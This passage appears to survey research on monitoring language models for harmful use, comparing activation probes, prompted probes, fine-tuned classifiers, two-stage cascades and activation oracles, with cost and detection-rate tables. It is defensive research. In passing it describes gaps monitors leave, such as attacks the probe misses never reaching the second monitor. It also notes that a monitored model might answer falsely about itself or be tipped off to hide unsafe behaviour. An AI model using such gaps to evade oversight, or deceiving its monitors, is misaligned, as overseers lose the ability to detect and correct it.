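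Probes for harassment and violence were trained on English text and tested for transfer to other languages, then trained on single messages and tested on conversations. Prompted probes matched or beat plain probes with the same in-distribution score in all four cases. SAE probes, which used each feature's maximum over all tokens, did well in-distribution but transferred worse than plain probes in two of the four cases, mainly when the language changed. The test sets are small. With 149 positive and 373 negative passages for harassment, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, and the standard error is larger when the passages are split by language or format.

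Combining probing with prompting helped little. Prompted probing on SAE features was about as good as SAE probing alone. A classifier given both the probe's score and the model's yes-or-no score did no better than the better of the two scores alone.

Tillman and Mossing warn that their zero-shot results probably understate how well prompting works, because they put little work into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They also have no fine-tuned classifier for comparison, though anecdotally a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

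A model might also give false answers about its own outputs. A monitoring question could even alert it to cover up unsafe behaviour. A plain probe adds nothing to the model's input, so it can't alert the model in this way. None of the experiments used a model with a reason to deceive its monitor.

### Why a question may help

A model's activations help it predict the text that follows. At the end of an insulting message, the activation may mostly represent how a reply would begin, and a label such as "harassment" may matter little for predicting that. If a question about harassment comes next, predicting the answer requires the label. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the model then gathers the relevant information from earlier tokens and concentrates it at the last token. When training data was plentiful, SAE probes that pool over all tokens did about as well without a question, which suggests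 that much of this information was already present in the earlier activations.

The model's own answer also comes from a linear score. If $x$ is the last token's activation after the final layer and normalisation, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the output weights for the two words, the zero-shot score is

$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot x.$$

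The weights that produce a prompted model's answer come from its general training, so they need no labels, but they are the same whether the task is detecting harassment, detecting violence or classifying film reviews. A prompted probe learns weights for one task, using activations from an earlier layer. The learned weights may be worse than the fixed ones when there are very few labels, but with more labels they can correct for a model that answers "No" too readily to certain kinds of text.

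*Prompted to Discriminate* tests which part of the added text helps. It compares instructions to read carefully, to classify the input as A or B (with the letters undefined), and to classify it as malicious or benign. Each cell in the table gives the change in AUROC, then the change in recall at 1% false positives (in percentage points), relative to a last-token probe without added text. The changes are averaged over datasets left out of training.

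| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.004, −9.1 | +0.006, +17.3 | +0.008, +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036, −8.4 | +0.027, +17.6 | +0.012, +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038, +19.6 | +0.032, +24.2 | +0.006, +4.5 |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* concludes that the ranking improves because the model has to classify the input, whatever the classes are. But the choice of classes also mattered for Llama, where an instruction to classify by length lowered AUROC by 0.016 and one to classify by grammar raised it by 0.020.

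Naming the behaviour matters more for a monitor with a strict threshold. On Llama, average recall at 1% false positives rose from 31% to 51% with the real labels and fell to 22% with the meaningless labels A and B. Recall at one threshold is noisy, but the real labels did better than A and B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

Some of the gain comes from having any text after the message, because the probe then always reads the same final words. On Gemma, adding any of the texts raised the AUROC of a difference-of-means direction on an unfamiliar source of attacks from 0.74 to about 0.93. Probes that pool over many tokens also improved, though on Llama and Gemma an irrelevant sentence about the ocean usually gave more than half of the improvement. A developer should therefore compare a question with neutral text of the same length.

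### Tuned prompts and fine-tuned classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues gave prompted models a better chance when they compared monitors for high-stakes conversations. They wrote four prompts and used 1,908 labelled conversations to choose the best one for each model, so their zero-shot baseline used labels, though not for training. To avoid refusals, they compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, one for high stakes and one for low. They also fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on the synthetic messages used to train the probes.

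The probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs on the outside datasets comparable to those of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They beat the prompted Llama-3.1-8B and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, but did worse than fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the larger prompted models. The attention probe takes about 16,000 operations per token by the paper's count, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, so it uses roughly a millionth of the compute. The probe's figure excludes the compute the monitored model uses to produce its activations.

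Probes look worse against prompted models at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the best prompted model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for the best probe. Even prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more than the probes, despite having a lower AUROC. The size of the best model's lead in AUROC is unclear, because the paper gives prompted Llama-3.3-70B an average of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, compared with 0.916 for the probe.

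Letting models reason before they answered raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. The two 1B models often failed to give a valid answer.

McKenzie and colleagues also varied the number of synthetic training messages. Probes needed about as many as a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and fewer than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The larger classifier outperformed the probes when trained on the full set of about 8,000, so fine-tuning works better when labels are plentiful. Adding real examples from the target datasets raised the probes' performance above that of the prompted 70B model, but the paper doesn't report results for a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples.

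Tillman and Mossing's probes outperformed zero-shot prompting without such additions. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to their own more carefully chosen prompts and to the larger shift between their training and test data. Both explanations are plausible, and they suggest that a probe outperforms a good prompt only when its training data resemble the conversations it will monitor.

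A developer can also retrain just part of the monitored model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), on requests for help with biological weapons. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts to train probes, separate classifiers of several sizes, and copies of a large model's last layer. Each copy runs alongside the original layer, so retraining it doesn't change the model's replies. The table uses their illustrative costs because the real ones are confidential.

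| Monitor | Compute, as a share of the large model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Prompted probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier that costs 25% |

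The prompted probe used about 30 times as much compute as a plain probe with better pooling, but had no clear advantage over it. This agrees with Tillman and Mossing's finding that adding a question to the prompt helps most when labels are scarce. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The retrained layer did better on unfamiliar attacks than expected from its performance on the training distribution, perhaps because it builds on a larger model's activations.

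### Newer prompted models

Most of the prompted models above date from 2024. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues compared their cyber-misuse monitor with three much newer prompted models. The monitor is a small recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, and has about 350,000 weights. Each prompted model received the same cyber policy and scored each request, action or explanation from 0 to 100 in a single call.

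The table shows the share of harmful examples caught at thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations. The share of harmless examples actually flagged is in brackets.

| Monitor | Pieces of agent conversations | Whole agent conversations | Isolated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% (10.8%) | 94.1% (5.4%) | 78.7% (5.7%) |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% (7.2%) | 92.6% (5.9%) | 75.5% (2.9%) |
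| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% (5.1%) | 90.7% (5.3%) | 76.7% (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% (3.5%) | 85.8% (4.8%) | 74.8% (2.3%) |

The probe outperformed the prompted models mainly at finding where in a conversation harm occurred. Part of its lead on individual pieces came from flagging more harmless ones, but it also led when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors over the same range of false positive rates, up to 10%. It was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at deciding whether a whole conversation contained harm. All three prompted models did better than the probe on isolated requests over the same range of false positive rates. They also flagged at most 0.09% of harmless coding sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%, although they scored whole sessions instead of monitoring continuously.

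This comparison also favours the probe because the same procedure labelled its training data and the main test, whereas the prompted models had to infer the boundary between harm and legitimate security work from a written policy. The comparison includes no linear probe. A simpler nonlinear probe without recurrence caught 83.3% of the harmful pieces, so a probe on activations can compete with recent prompted models, but a developer with a few hundred labels shouldn't expect a linear probe to do so.

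*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a logistic regression probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. On datasets left out of training, the probe caught 70% of plainly harmful requests, while a Llama model prompted without examples caught 86%. For malicious instructions hidden in other content, the probe caught 67% and the prompted model 7%. LlamaGuard, a fine-tuned safety classifier, caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 27% of the hidden instructions. Each method used its own threshold, so differences in false positive rates may explain some of the gaps between methods. Still, LlamaGuard's results show that a fine-tuned classifier's detection rate can depend heavily on the type of attack.

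### Passing suspicious cases to a second monitor

A probe is cheap enough to run on every conversation, and a large model can then check the few that look suspicious. If the probe costs $C_1$ per conversation, the large model costs $C_2$, and the probe passes on a share $f$ of conversations, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

This example uses the earlier service, which has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and assumes that each conversation has 1,000 tokens. The second monitor is a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which takes about 140 billion operations per token. The detection rates below are invented. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations.

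| Monitor | Operations per day | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% false positives | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 50 | 10,000 |
| Llama alone, 1% false positives | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 80 | 10,000 |
| Probe passes on 5%, Llama decides | $7 \times 10^{18}$ | 72 | 500 |

The combination takes a twentieth as much compute as running Llama on everything. The last row assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, so Llama catches 80% of the 90 harmful conversations it receives and flags 1% of the 50,000 harmless ones. In the worst case, the probe passes on every harmless conversation that Llama would wrongly flag, so all 10,000 false alarms remain. Llama can't catch the ten harmful conversations that the probe misses, because it never receives them. A developer should therefore choose the probe's threshold for high recall and use the second monitor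 to reduce the false alarms.

In practice, probes and text classifiers seem to make at least partly independent errors. In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* found that their errors were uncorrelated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts to compare a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores did with each other.

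The 2025 Anthropic study uses the same one-threshold design as the example, with its strongest fine-tuned classifier as the second monitor. Using either a moving-average probe or one retrained layer as the first monitor cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. At some thresholds, the combination was slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first monitor had removed more false alarms than real attacks. But the people who wrote the attacks were not trying to defeat these monitors, and the stronger classifier never checks an attack that gets past the probe.

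McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations about which the probe is least certain to a language model for a second score. They rank all conversations by the probe's score, select the $k$% closest to the median, and average the two scores for each of these. With 1,000 conversations and $k = 10$, the language model scores those ranked 451 to 550. The rest keep the probe's score.

With this rule, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations worked as well as using it on all of them. A probe combined with a fine-tuned 1B model did better than either one alone, although the 1B model was worse than the probe. The probe combined with a prompted Gemma-3-1B did much worse than the probe alone, so averaging in a weak monitor can make results worse. No combination beat the prompted 70B model's best result.

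The median rule suits test sets in which half of the conversations are high-stakes. If only one in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the median one is almost certainly harmless, and the rule would use the large model on ordinary chats. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the rule for real deployments.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds instead. Inputs scoring below the lower one count as harmless, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. The table shows why the combination might help. Its last column is the team's weighted error, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

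| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Probe, maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |

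Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks as the probe, while the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and long attacks. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Using the probe and sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, and a combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The small gain in accuracy is uncertain, and much harder to trust than the saving, because the error bars overlap and the team drew the cost curve by trying many thresholds and plotting the results on test data.

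### Models that answer questions about activations

*Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tunes language models to answer any question about a model's activations. This would combine the flexibility of prompting with a probe's access to the model's internal state. A developer could ask such a model whether an activation shows deception, without first training a deception probe. But the model often answers even when it is uncertain, and its answers come without a reliable measure of confidence.

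*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at ICML 2026, tested released oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and made up details when asked to be specific. An oracle can also seem to read hidden information from an activation when it is only reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that text.

The oracles scored at or near chance on all three tasks that ruled out this shortcut. They could not predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it. They also could not reliably detect when the model had changed its conclusion to please a user without mentioning the user in its reasoning, or identify the missing information in a logic puzzle. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting an artificially altered activation.

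*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes the training data and feeds in activations from several layers to reduce these problems. Even after further training on specific tasks, its oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A developer who has some labelled examples of a known behaviour therefore has little reason to use an oracle instead of a probe.

### Choosing a method

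The label counts below are rough, because the number of labels a probe needs to outperform prompting depends on the behaviour and on how good the prompt is. If the monitored model might hide its own misbehaviour, a developer should prompt a different model to check for it.

| Labelled examples | Compute available | Expected shift from the training data | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A language model pass over every text | Any | Zero-shot prompting, with several prompts compared on a small labelled set |
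| None | Almost none | Any | A plain probe trained on synthetic text, with real conversations for testing |
| 10 to 100 | A short question after each text | Small or moderate | Prompted probing that names the behaviour, with zero-shot prompting as the score to beat |
| 10 to 100 | Almost none | Small | A plain probe with mean pooling |
| Hundreds to a few thousand | Almost none | Small | A plain probe, or an SAE probe if a suitable SAE already exists |
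| Hundreds to a few thousand | A language model pass over a few percent of texts | Large | A plain probe with a low threshold, followed by a prompted model |
| Tens of thousands | One extra layer or a small separate model | Small or moderate | A retrained last layer or a fine-tuned classifier |
| Hundreds of thousands, with harmful passages marked | A small network on every token | Small, with long agent conversations in the training data | A recurrent probe |
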